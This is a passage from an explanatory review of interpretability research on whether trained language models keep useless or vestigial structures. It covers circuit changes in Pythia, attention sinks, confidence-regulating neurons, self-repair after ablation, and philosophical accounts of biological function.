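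Yao and colleagues measured a component's role by its effect on the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, defined as the average difference in their log probabilities. Necessity is the share of this preference that disappears when they replace the component's output with its average. In the finished model, replacing one head's output this way lowered the preference from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Sufficiency measures how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they replace the component's output with its output on a sentence with the other subject, "key" instead of "keys".

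The table shows how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject it took to reach 50% on both measures. It also gives the lower of the two scores for one head in layer 15 and one in layer 13.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Layer 15 head | Layer 13 head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
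| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons also fell in all ten versions of Pythia-410M, which differed in their random seeds. In two of them, it later rose again when the loss spiked. The leading head changed in six of the ten.

The more than 500 neurons that dropped out of the count may still contribute, because a few neurons that get much stronger can reach 50% by themselves. Many of the important neurons were also reused, first passing their information through the layer 15 head and later through the layer 13 head.

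The layer 15 head is a better candidate for a vestigial structure. It was once the most important head for agreement and now has almost no role in it. But its score covers only this task, and the head may help with others. The score also depends on the head's effect on the verb, so it can't show whether the head still carries the subject's number, which the rest of the model no longer uses, or has lost that function.

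Yao and colleagues have not explained the change conclusively, but they suggest that the early, widely spread circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one. Researchers could test this by suppressing the layer 15 head early in training and checking whether the layer 13 head still takes over.

### Features that persist

Most features seem to last once training has formed them. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to track features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. A crosscoder is a version of the sparse autoencoder that describes several checkpoints with one shared set of features. Features present in the random starting weights dipped early, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000, and in Pythia-160M most of these were present in over 60% of the checkpoints.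 Because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 10,000 steps, 60% of the checkpoints does not mean 60% of training.

Persistence is only one of the three conditions, since a feature can last because it is still useful. Ge and colleagues found a possible exception in Pythia-160M, where three features were each, in turn, the largest contributor to subject-verb agreement. Two of them mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", one more accurately than the other. The less accurate feature could have become vestigial if it stayed strong after losing its influence, but it may still have been useful after another feature became the largest contributor.

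To measure how much persistent features matter, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features that were active on the same tokens. They found 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one were already present.

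Stecher and colleagues then removed all the persistent features at once, across four layers. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of less persistent features that were also active across the contexts of many narrower features, and of features with no narrower ones beneath them. The table shows how much each removal raised the loss above the model's loss when running on the autoencoders' reconstructions.

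| Features removed | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Less persistent, with narrower features beneath them | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| No narrower features beneath them | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the larger model, the persistent features clearly matter most. In the smaller one, the effect of persistence is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the first two groups overlap widely (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). The finished models depend on the persistent features, so these are not scaffolds in the sense used here, although Stecher and colleagues call them a "carrier scaffold".

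In Pythia-160M, the 51 persistent features differed greatly in their effect on the loss. Of these, 32 had a fairly clear meaning, such as words that open a sentence, and removing them together raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to fragments of characters and encoding errors, raised it by 0.91 nats. The 32 features therefore persist with no measurable benefit, but the confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.17 nats, so a substantial benefit remains possible. No separate measurement shows whether these 32 were useful earlier in training.

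A feature can also persist while its effect on the model changes, and it may take on a new role. The persistent features responded to much the same tokens from step 1,000 onwards, but the directions they added to the activations kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 back into the finished models, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger. This was slightly worse than removing the features.

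### Suppressing a structure during training

Ablating a structure in a finished network can't show whether the network needed it to learn. Chen and colleagues tested this directly in BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. These heads appear abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

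To control this structure, Chen and colleagues trained on

L + λ Σ γ(i, j),

where L is the ordinary loss, the sum covers grammatically related pairs of words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

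| Grammatical attention | Loss (nats) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. The rest of the network could adapt during the whole run, so the loss of accuracy did not come only from the disruption of removing part of a trained network. Training did not produce an equally good alternative within 100,000 steps.

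The short suppression shows that the network did not need grammatical attention at the start of training. When it was suppressed, another strategy appeared at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think this strategy normally competes with grammatical attention. If they lifted the penalty well before that point, grammatical attention later formed sooner and more strongly than usual. If they waited too long, its sudden appearance never happened. The worst models came from lifting the penalty while the other strategy was forming.

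Brief suppression had a small benefit of 0.02 nats, which was no longer statistically significant in longer runs. The penalty discourages attention between related words whatever its purpose, so some of the damage from long suppression may come from losing information that has little to do with grammar.

Grammatical attention doesn't fit the pattern of a scaffold, which a network needs early in training but not later. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pruning the heads responsible for it from a finished network did more damage than pruning other heads. But suppressing these heads throughout training can't show whether the network needs them to learn, needs them once trained, or both, because they are missing at both stages. A more direct test would be to let the heads form, then suppress them for the rest of training and check whether the model keeps its grammatical ability.

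### How many cases are vestigial

None of the structures described here has been shown to meet all three conditions. The layer 15 head in Pythia-1B has not been tested for other uses or checked to see whether it still carries the subject's number. There is no evidence that the 32 features in Pythia-160M helped earlier in training, and the estimate of the harm they do now is too uncertain. The components left over after cleanup in grokking are another candidate because they do slight harm, but it isn't clear that they are remains of the memorized answers.

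This is weak evidence that vestigial structures are rare, since none of these experiments tested all three conditions on the same structure. One could ablate the layer 15 head at steps 5,000 and 143,000, measure the loss on varied text, and probe the head's output at both checkpoints for the subject's number. If ablation raised the loss only at the first checkpoint and the probe succeeded at both, the head would be a good example of a vestigial structure, provided that no backup compensated for its removal.

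### What fine-tuning could leave behind

Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, could create vestigial structures quickly because it changes the loss. For example, a circuit for French grammar lowers the loss on ordinary web text, but may not lower it when developers fine-tune the model only on computer code. The circuit would then be vestigial for the new loss, even if it still helped on web text.

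Weight decay would remove little of such a circuit in a short fine-tuning run. If the run lasts 1,000 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, then by the earlier formula a weight with no gradient keeps e^(−0.001), or 99.9%, of its size. The circuit would change substantially only if training on the new task updated the same weights. LoRA leaves all the original weights unchanged, though the trained addition may cancel their effect.

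Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will change the directions that persistent features add to the activations, while the features keep responding to the same tokens. They leave this to future experiments. If they are right, finding an old feature after fine-tuning would not show that it still has the same function.

Fine-tuning also makes it easy to test whether a structure used to help, because researchers can ablate it just before the new training begins. After fine-tuning, they could repeat the ablation on the new data and check whether the structure's weights and activity have survived. They could also test the fine-tuned model on the original text to see whether the circuit still works there or the new training has disabled it.

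## Uses that the usual tests miss

A structure can look vestigial because the test missed what it does now. The argument's fourth premise, that a structure which lowers the loss shows a benefit when measured, often fails in practice. In pre-caching, for example, the benefit comes at later positions, so a test of the next token misses it. In other cases the benefit is rare, reaches the output indirectly, or is hidden because other components compensate for the ablation.

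### Benefits on rare inputs

Suppose a circuit saves 2 nats on one token in a million and does nothing on the rest. It lowers the average loss by 0.000002 nats. To detect this, an experimenter could run the intact and ablated models on the same million tokens and average the differences. The difference is 2 on about one token and 0 on the others, so its standard deviation is about 0.002. The standard error of the average is 0.002/√1,000,000, or 0.000002, which is as large as the benefit. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing no token on which the circuit helps.

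The ratio of the benefit to its standard error is √(Np), where N is the number of tokens and p is the fraction on which the circuit helps. If the circuit helps on one token in a million, a ratio of five takes 25 million tokens. Real ablations also change the loss slightly on tokens where the circuit isn't needed. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, even a ratio of three takes about 230 million tokens.

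Training uses far more text than the usual tests do. If a circuit helps on one token in a million, a run on 10 trillion tokens includes 10 million tokens on which it helps. With batches of 4 million tokens, about 98% of training steps include at least one of them.

The optimizer determines whether this reduction in loss is enough to maintain the circuit. With a penalty of strength 0.1 on squared weights, a circuit with a weight norm of 0.1 adds 0.0005 to the penalized objective, 250 times the amount by which it reduces the loss. But AdamW's rescaling would still give weights that serve only this circuit steps of nearly normal size. If other features use the same weights, their larger gradients would dominate the rescaling, and the updates would do little to maintain the rare circuit.

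A test on the right tokens would need only a few examples, since the benefit there is 2 nats, but those tokens are hard to find. Finding them is easier when the benefit depends on the kind of text, as with the LLaMA-2-7B heads mentioned earlier, which could affect the loss on GitHub code but not on Wikipedia text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows that one such head attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but to many different tokens on code.

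### Heads that attend to the first token

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a standard head always has to attend to something. It can still output almost nothing by putting most of its attention on a token whose value, the information the token passes on, is close to zero. If 95% of the attention goes to such a token, the values of all the other tokens have a total weight of only 5% in the output. Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way an attention sink, and it is usually the first token.

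An attention head can attend to a sink when its function isn't needed, so that it adds little to the output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, which has the smallest value vector in the paper's example.

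*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax makes an attention sink unavoidable for one task. Each sequence has an opening marker, a trigger token and otherwise random content. The model must output the average of the content so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. Softmax attention weights must add up to 1, and a single attention layer can't give all content a value of zero, because it would then have nothing to average at the trigger. So as the layer's error approaches zero, its attention to the marker must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do this at some position. The paper also shows that ReLU attention, whose weights can add up to any amount, can solve the task without a sink.

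The proof explains how a useful head could look idle on most tokens, but it doesn't show that every idle head has a trigger. Training can also make a sink stronger than its task requires. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* analyses a small transformer that normally predicts from the current token alone but copies the preceding token after certain triggers. As attention to the first token grows, that token's value shrinks, which makes it a better place to put attention. Attention to the first token kept growing even after 1,000 steps, when the errors on both parts of the task had almost vanished. In a simplified version of the model, many sink strengths give the same minimum loss.

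Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also slow the mixing of information between positions. Attention does this mixing, and too much of it makes the activations for different tokens too similar. If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, sinks hardly formed when the training texts were 128 tokens long but were common when the texts were longer.

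They argue in part that sinks must be important because they are widespread and gradient descent produces them. This assumes what is in question here, since gradient descent also produces structure with no use. Their experiments give mixed evidence. Removing the opening marker from a model that had always seen it in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 nats, so that model depended on its sink token. But two other models, with 28% and 91% sink heads, both had a loss of 2.67.

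Many sink heads may do as little as they seem to. When Sok and colleagues silenced heads one at a time, accuracy on MMLU hardly changed for those with the most attention on the opening marker. MMLU could still miss the effect of a head that is active mainly on code. A strong sink also doesn't prove that a head is useless. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similar sink scores could have opposite effects on performance.

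*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) found that resetting and retraining idle heads gave them working attention patterns, and calls such heads dormant rather than redundant. This shows that the model had spare capacity, but capacity it wasn't using can't have been lowering its loss.

No single explanation is likely to cover every sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that each component behind the sinks in GPT-2 is unnecessary for sinks in other models.

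### Neurons that set the model's confidence

Some neurons affect the output only through normalization. To estimate what a neuron in the last layer does, researchers often multiply its outgoing weights by the output matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons for which this product is nearly the same for every token. Raising all the scores equally doesn't change the probabilities, so by this test the neurons seem to do nothing. But their outgoing weights are unusually large, even though the models were trained with weight decay.

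The neurons write to directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions. Writing to them increases the overall size of the activations, and the final normalization layer divides by that size, so all the output scores shrink together.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If such a neuron makes the activations 1.41 times as large, the scores become 1.41 and 0, and the probability falls to 80%. The loss rises by 0.09 nats if the first token is correct and falls by 0.50 nats if it is wrong. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the first token is wrong in more than about 15% of such cases.

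Stolfo and colleagues tested this on 25,600 tokens of web text by replacing neurons' activations with their averages, once with the normalization free to adjust and once with its scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same both times. For six of the confidence neurons, it was much smaller with the scale fixed, so most of their effect came through normalization. Similar neurons appeared in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

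An ordinary ablation that measures the loss can detect neurons that adjust a model's confidence. Tests that leave out normalization miss them. Tests that count correct answers also miss them, because removing these neurons rarely changes the most likely token. Stolfo and colleagues measured the absolute change in loss, which counts increases and decreases alike, so their figures do not give the net benefit. Neurons that reduce confidence raised the loss where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong.

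### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred token.

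"The Hydra Effect" reports that when an attention layer was disabled, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, an effect named after the monster that regrows its heads. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

This model repairs itself even though it was trained without dropout. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, since it makes backups useful during training. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break components by itself, which would also make backups useful.

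*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures self-repair in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Ann and Ben met, Ben gave a book to". Three heads copy the right name, "Ann", to the output. Removing them lowers the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads while holding the backups at their original outputs lowers the gap by a further 0.57.

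### Backups or standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers another explanation of self-repair, in which some components oppose others all the time, and removing a component also ends the opposition to it. On this account, no component switches on after an ablation.

The main experiments used four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the experimenters set their activation to

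a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ.

Here m is the neuron's average activation on the current statement and its partner, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. The dose λ controls how much of the signal remains. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner statement.

They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. It approximately followed

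E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose and γ is the strength of the coupling to the core neuron. The paper calls a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

A neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements, its "own" term is −0.33 and its γ is −0.73. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model, which opposes the right verdict, −0.33 at a dose of 0, and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only −1.06 and +0.40 might conclude that the neuron had taken over the job, although it responded in the same proportion throughout.

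Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a reliably nonzero γ. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two unseen doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In the GPT-2 task with names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Two hardly responded, and the last had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled another head that influenced it.

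The evidence for the law is limited. The four larger models did only one task, with one answer position. The experimenters chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not apply elsewhere. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. A curve through the same three doses predicted the unseen ones better than the line did, so the data show a smooth response but not an exactly linear one. The GPT-2 result is also fragile, because without the intact dose, two of the heads failed the test and one head that the intervention could not reach passed it.

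The same component could fit both descriptions. With an "own" term of 0.1 and a γ of −0.1, a component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 once the signal is gone, so it would look like a dormant backup. The disagreement is over whether such components respond in proportion to the lost signal or switch on at a threshold. The results at intermediate doses favour a proportional response, as does the finding in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the backups respond more strongly as more of the main heads are removed. But the dose measurements are averages over hundreds of prompts, so switches with different thresholds on different prompts could also produce a smooth line.

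### Why keep a component that opposes the right answer?

A component can oppose the right answer on one task and still lower the loss overall. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a component in GPT-2 Small: head 7 of layer 10, which has by far the strongest coupling of the seven heads above. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

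In the task with names, the right answer is a repeated word, so the head makes the model less likely to predict it. But on ordinary web text the head reduces the loss, and McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression explains 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Half of the benefit comes from the 5% of tokens on which the head has the greatest effect. Removing the three heads that copy the right name leaves this head with less to suppress, so it suppresses less. This reaction, together with that of a similar head, accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

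Better calibration, meaning a closer match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, could explain the benefit. Suppose earlier components give a repeated word a probability of 90% in cases where it is right only 70% of the time. The average loss, counting everything else as one alternative, is

−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76 nats.

If an opposing component lowers the probability to 70%, the average loss falls to 0.61 nats, but the loss when the word is right rises from 0.11 to 0.36. An experimenter who tested only the cases where the word is right would conclude that the component did harm.

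The experiments on true and false statements included only the pairs that the model judged correctly, so they can't show whether the 52 counterweights improve calibration. To find out, researchers could ablate the counterweights and measure the loss on all statements, including those the model gets wrong.

Calibration doesn't explain why the network has a separate component to oppose the copying heads, since training could have weakened those heads instead. An opposing head may have an advantage because it can respond to the combined prediction of many earlier components, but McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why models form such heads.

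Some opposition may have no purpose. In the earlier two-weight example, the negative weight was there only because of where training started. Weight decay would remove this kind of opposition over time, but not opposition that lowered the loss enough to outweigh the decay penalty.

### Why ablation methods disagree

The dose formula also shows why replacing an activation with zero, its average or its value on another text can give different results. Replacing the activation with a value v is equivalent to a dose of

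λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

If a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, then m is 2. The difference Δ is −2 for a true statement and 2 for a false one.

| Replacement value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Average (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a true statement (3) | 1 | −1 |
| Value from a false statement (1) | −1 | 1 |

Setting the activation to zero reverses and strengthens the signal on a true statement and doubles it on a false one. Replacing the activation with a value from another statement either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it, so this removes the signal only on average over many replacements. Of the three methods, only setting the activation to its average value removes the signal on each statement.

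The average is less reliable in real networks because a neuron's activations differ from one pair of statements to another. If they are 2.1 and 1.9 on one pair and the average over the dataset is 2.3, replacing the activation with that average gives a dose of 3 on the true statement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that in GPT-2, average ablation put 40% of prompt pairs outside the range in which the law holds for one head that copies names, and 8% for another.

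Self-repair also makes ablation disagree with direct measurements of a component's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a component that adds x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. The first component's direct contribution is x, but ablating it also removes the later response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is more relevant to explaining what training supports, because the gradient also includes the later response's effect.

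Normalization can have a similar effect. Removing a component may make the activations smaller, so normalization divides by less and strengthens what remains. This contributes to self-repair in some cases but does not seem to explain the main results above. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scale fixed and found that the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their measured importance.

### Removing several components at once

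If one component compensates for another, experimenters have to remove both to measure their combined effect. In GPT-2, three heads copy names and eight others act as their backups. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A joint test can also suggest that components contribute little, even in combination. Removing 32 persistent features of Pythia-160M together hardly changed the loss.

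Testing every combination of attention heads soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this work by starting with heads already known to matter. It needs only two measurements for each remaining head, one before and one after removing the known heads, plus two reference measurements.

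The paper proves that the first of these measurements may not be enough. One can build a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects until the main component is removed.

Joint ablation can reveal a benefit, but it can also exaggerate one, because removing many components may put the network in a state it never encountered in training. To control for this, the experimenters removed 16 other groups of three heads whose removal had similar effects on the output. Removing these groups identified the backups no better than chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

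### What would count against a hidden use

If a test finds no benefit from a structure, someone can always suggest that it helps on rarer inputs or that another component compensates when it is removed. To make the claim of a hidden use testable, they should specify the inputs on which the structure helps, how it affects the output, or which components hide its effect. Researchers can then look where the use should be easiest to find. For a sink head, they could search code, other languages and long texts for tokens on which the head attends away from the sink, and ablate it on those tokens.

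A broad search can also put an upper bound on the size of a hidden benefit. Suppose researchers ablate a structure on 100 million tokens, sampled at random from the training data, and never see the loss change by more than 0.01 nats. They can be 95% confident that larger changes occur on fewer than three tokens in 100 million. Even if the structure saved 10 nats on each of those tokens, that would lower the average loss by less than 0.0000003 nats. Smaller changes could still add up to a benefit, but researchers could estimate their average with a standard error of at most 0.000001 nats. To find benefits that backup structures hide, they would need to repeat the search with the likely backups removed.

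Researchers could also test for a use by halving the structure's strength, disabling any known backups and resuming training on the original data without weight decay. If the structure lowers the loss, the gradient should tend to restore it, although this might take many steps when the benefit is rare. Failure to recover would therefore be evidence against a use, but recovery would not prove one, because updates to something else could restore a useless structure as a side effect.

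## What a structure's existence says about its purpose

When researchers say that an attention head is for copying names, they could mean that the head helps the model copy names now, or that training built the head because it helped in this way. Ablating the head in the finished network gives evidence for the first claim. The second is about the history of training, and either claim can be true without the other. Philosophers of biology have long debated the same ambiguity in statements such as "the function of the heart is to pump blood".

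### Two senses of function

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a part's function explains why the part is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives his analysis as two conditions. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not why animals have them, so the noise is a side effect.

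Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied Wright's "because" to natural selection. In their selected effects theory, a part's function is whatever past versions of it did that led selection to favour them. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of zebra stripes. Stripes seem to deter biting flies, and if striped zebras left more offspring for that reason, deterring flies is the function of stripes. Because this kind of function depends on the past, a part can have a function it cannot perform. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say it is malfunctioning.

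Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function does not explain why the part is there. In his account, researchers choose a capacity of the whole system, such as circulating blood, and a part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. This definition does not depend on the part's history, but it applies very broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a piece of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt helps control the flow, so it seems to have a function, although it is not there for that purpose.

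Cummins replied to such cases that there is no objective line between functions and side effects, because whether an effect counts as a function depends on which capacity researchers want to explain. He added that an explanation is interesting only if the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind. The dirt fails this test because blocking the flow is neither simpler than controlling it nor very different from it.

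Most interpretability research looks for functions in Cummins's sense. Researchers choose a behaviour, such as picking "is" or "are", and search for the components that contribute to it. The argument that useless structures should not exist mixes this sense with Wright's. Its second premise implies that every structure has a function in Wright's sense, but the argument needs the third and fourth premises to conclude that the structure also has one in Cummins's.

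### A vestigial circuit, an interference weight and a backup head

A vestigial circuit once lowered the loss, so the selected effects theory seems to give it a function it no longer performs. Biologists have the same difficulty with feathers, which may have spread first for display, then for warmth and later for flight. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only recent selection, but critics object that "recent" is vague. For networks trained with AdamW, one could define it more precisely. One natural choice is the window of past updates that the weights average over, which is about 33,000 steps with typical settings. By that measure, a circuit that stopped lowering the loss 100,000 steps ago would have lost its function. In Cummins's sense, the circuit has no function in predicting text, regardless of its history.

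The connection from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' small language model can only raise the loss, so it never had a selected function. It contributes to the model's errors, not to good predictions. Cummins's account allows researchers to analyse errors too, just as biologists can analyse how a part contributes to a disease, so someone studying the model's errors could say that the connection has a function.

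The backup heads in GPT-2 Small add little to name copying until experimenters remove the main heads. In Cummins's sense, their function is to help the model withstand damage. This is also their selected function only if they lowered the loss during training by compensating for failures of the main heads. Dropout would cause such failures, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. The head that suppresses repeated words was more likely selected for its benefit on ordinary text, with self-repair as a side effect.

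Some philosophers accept both senses, using one to explain why a part is present and the other to explain how the whole works. This seems reasonable for networks too, as long as researchers say which one they mean. The choice also affects what counts as a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. Under this definition, reading verb tense from a network with a probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network represents tense.

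### Does gradient descent select?

Natural selection favours variants that leave more copies, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is a selective process.

Garson argues that selection doesn't require reproduction. Neurons do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them functions. Critics reply that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson avoids assigning that function to hardness by requiring a population, which he defines as a group of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing.

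Some structures in networks compete with each other. In the transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, in-context learning and the strategy that replaced it competed for the same first-layer heads. In incidental polysemanticity, a feature's connections to different neurons also compete, but competition explains only why a single connection survives. Chance largely decides which one.

Wright's original analysis does not mention selection, so it may fit gradient descent better. If a circuit grows because strengthening it lowers the loss, it is there because of what it does. This link between what a structure does and why it exists is more direct than in evolution, where mutations arise whether or not they help.

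A positive gradient is still not enough to establish a function of this kind. In Kitkana and Arora's experiment, training strengthened digit recognition even though it was useless for the task. If the cosine between the task gradient and the gradient for digit recognition is c, removing the part of the update that points along the digit-recognition gradient reduces the fall in loss from a small step by a fraction c². At the average cosine of 0.0075, this reduction is less than 0.01%, which is why blocking digit recognition left the loss curves looking the same.

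Kitkana and Arora's method can be used as a general test for selected functions. If blocking a structure's growth does not slow the fall in loss, then its own effect on the loss is not why the structure grew.

### Spandrels and the adaptationist reply

In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized the habit of assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Their main example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where the arches under the dome leave tapering triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. They argued that these spaces are just a by-product of putting a dome on rounded arches, although mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architects designed the building around them.

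In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused other biologists of dividing organisms into traits and inventing a use for each one. They said that when one proposed use turned out to be wrong, biologists would look for another instead of considering that the trait might have none. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they keep proposing new hidden uses for an idle attention head.

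A by-product can later become useful. In 1982, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for traits that now serve a use that selection did not originally shape them for. The spare neurons in Sager and colleagues' networks are similar. The networks were first trained only on addition, and the spare neurons then helped them learn subtraction faster.

François, Hemery and colleagues (2015), in *Phenotypic spandrel*, proved that one biological by-product is unavoidable under certain conditions. Immune cells have to respond to foreign molecules and ignore the body's own, however many of each there are. In computer simulations of evolution, networks that could do this always had an undesirable trait that the simulations had not selected for. Molecules just below the threshold for a response interfered with those that would normally trigger one.

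In François and colleagues' simplest model, the cell responds if

T = (μ₁L₁ + μ₂L₂)/(L₁ + L₂)

reaches a threshold. Here L₁ and L₂ are the amounts of two kinds of molecule, and μ₁ and μ₂ measure how long each stays bound. Because T is an average, adding more of the same molecule does not change it, which is how the cell ignores quantity. Suppose the threshold is 4. Molecules with a μ of 4 trigger a response by themselves, but adding an equal amount with a μ of 3 lowers T to 3.5, and the response stops. The proof covers any network whose output varies smoothly with its inputs. A cell that responded only to the longest-binding molecule would escape the problem, because a maximum does not vary smoothly.

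We can apply the same standard to networks by asking whether the useful trait could exist without the by-product. By this test, overlap between features is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, but incidental polysemanticity is avoidable.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defended the adaptationist approach in 1983. He argued that asking what a structure is for had led to much of the progress in physiology. In his view, biologists should turn to chance only after adaptive explanations fail, because they can't prove directly that a trait arose by chance. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later questioned the St Mark's example. He argued that there were other ways to support a dome, so its builders may have chosen this shape partly because it suited the mosaics.

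Mayr's point about method is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can test directly whether a structure arose by chance or as a by-product. They can rerun training from a new random seed, turn off weight decay or give each position its own weights, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of the heart. Asking what an attention head is for is still a good way to find hypotheses, but researchers don't need to rule out every possible use before testing whether the head has one.

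### Dependence without improvement

Biologists have also explained how complexity can grow without any benefit. Arlin Stoltzfus developed one such explanation, constructive neutral evolution, in the 1990s. In this process, a protein that works alone happens to bind to a second protein. The first protein can then keep working after a mutation that would normally disable it, because the second one compensates. If the mutation spreads by chance, the organism needs both proteins but works no better than before.

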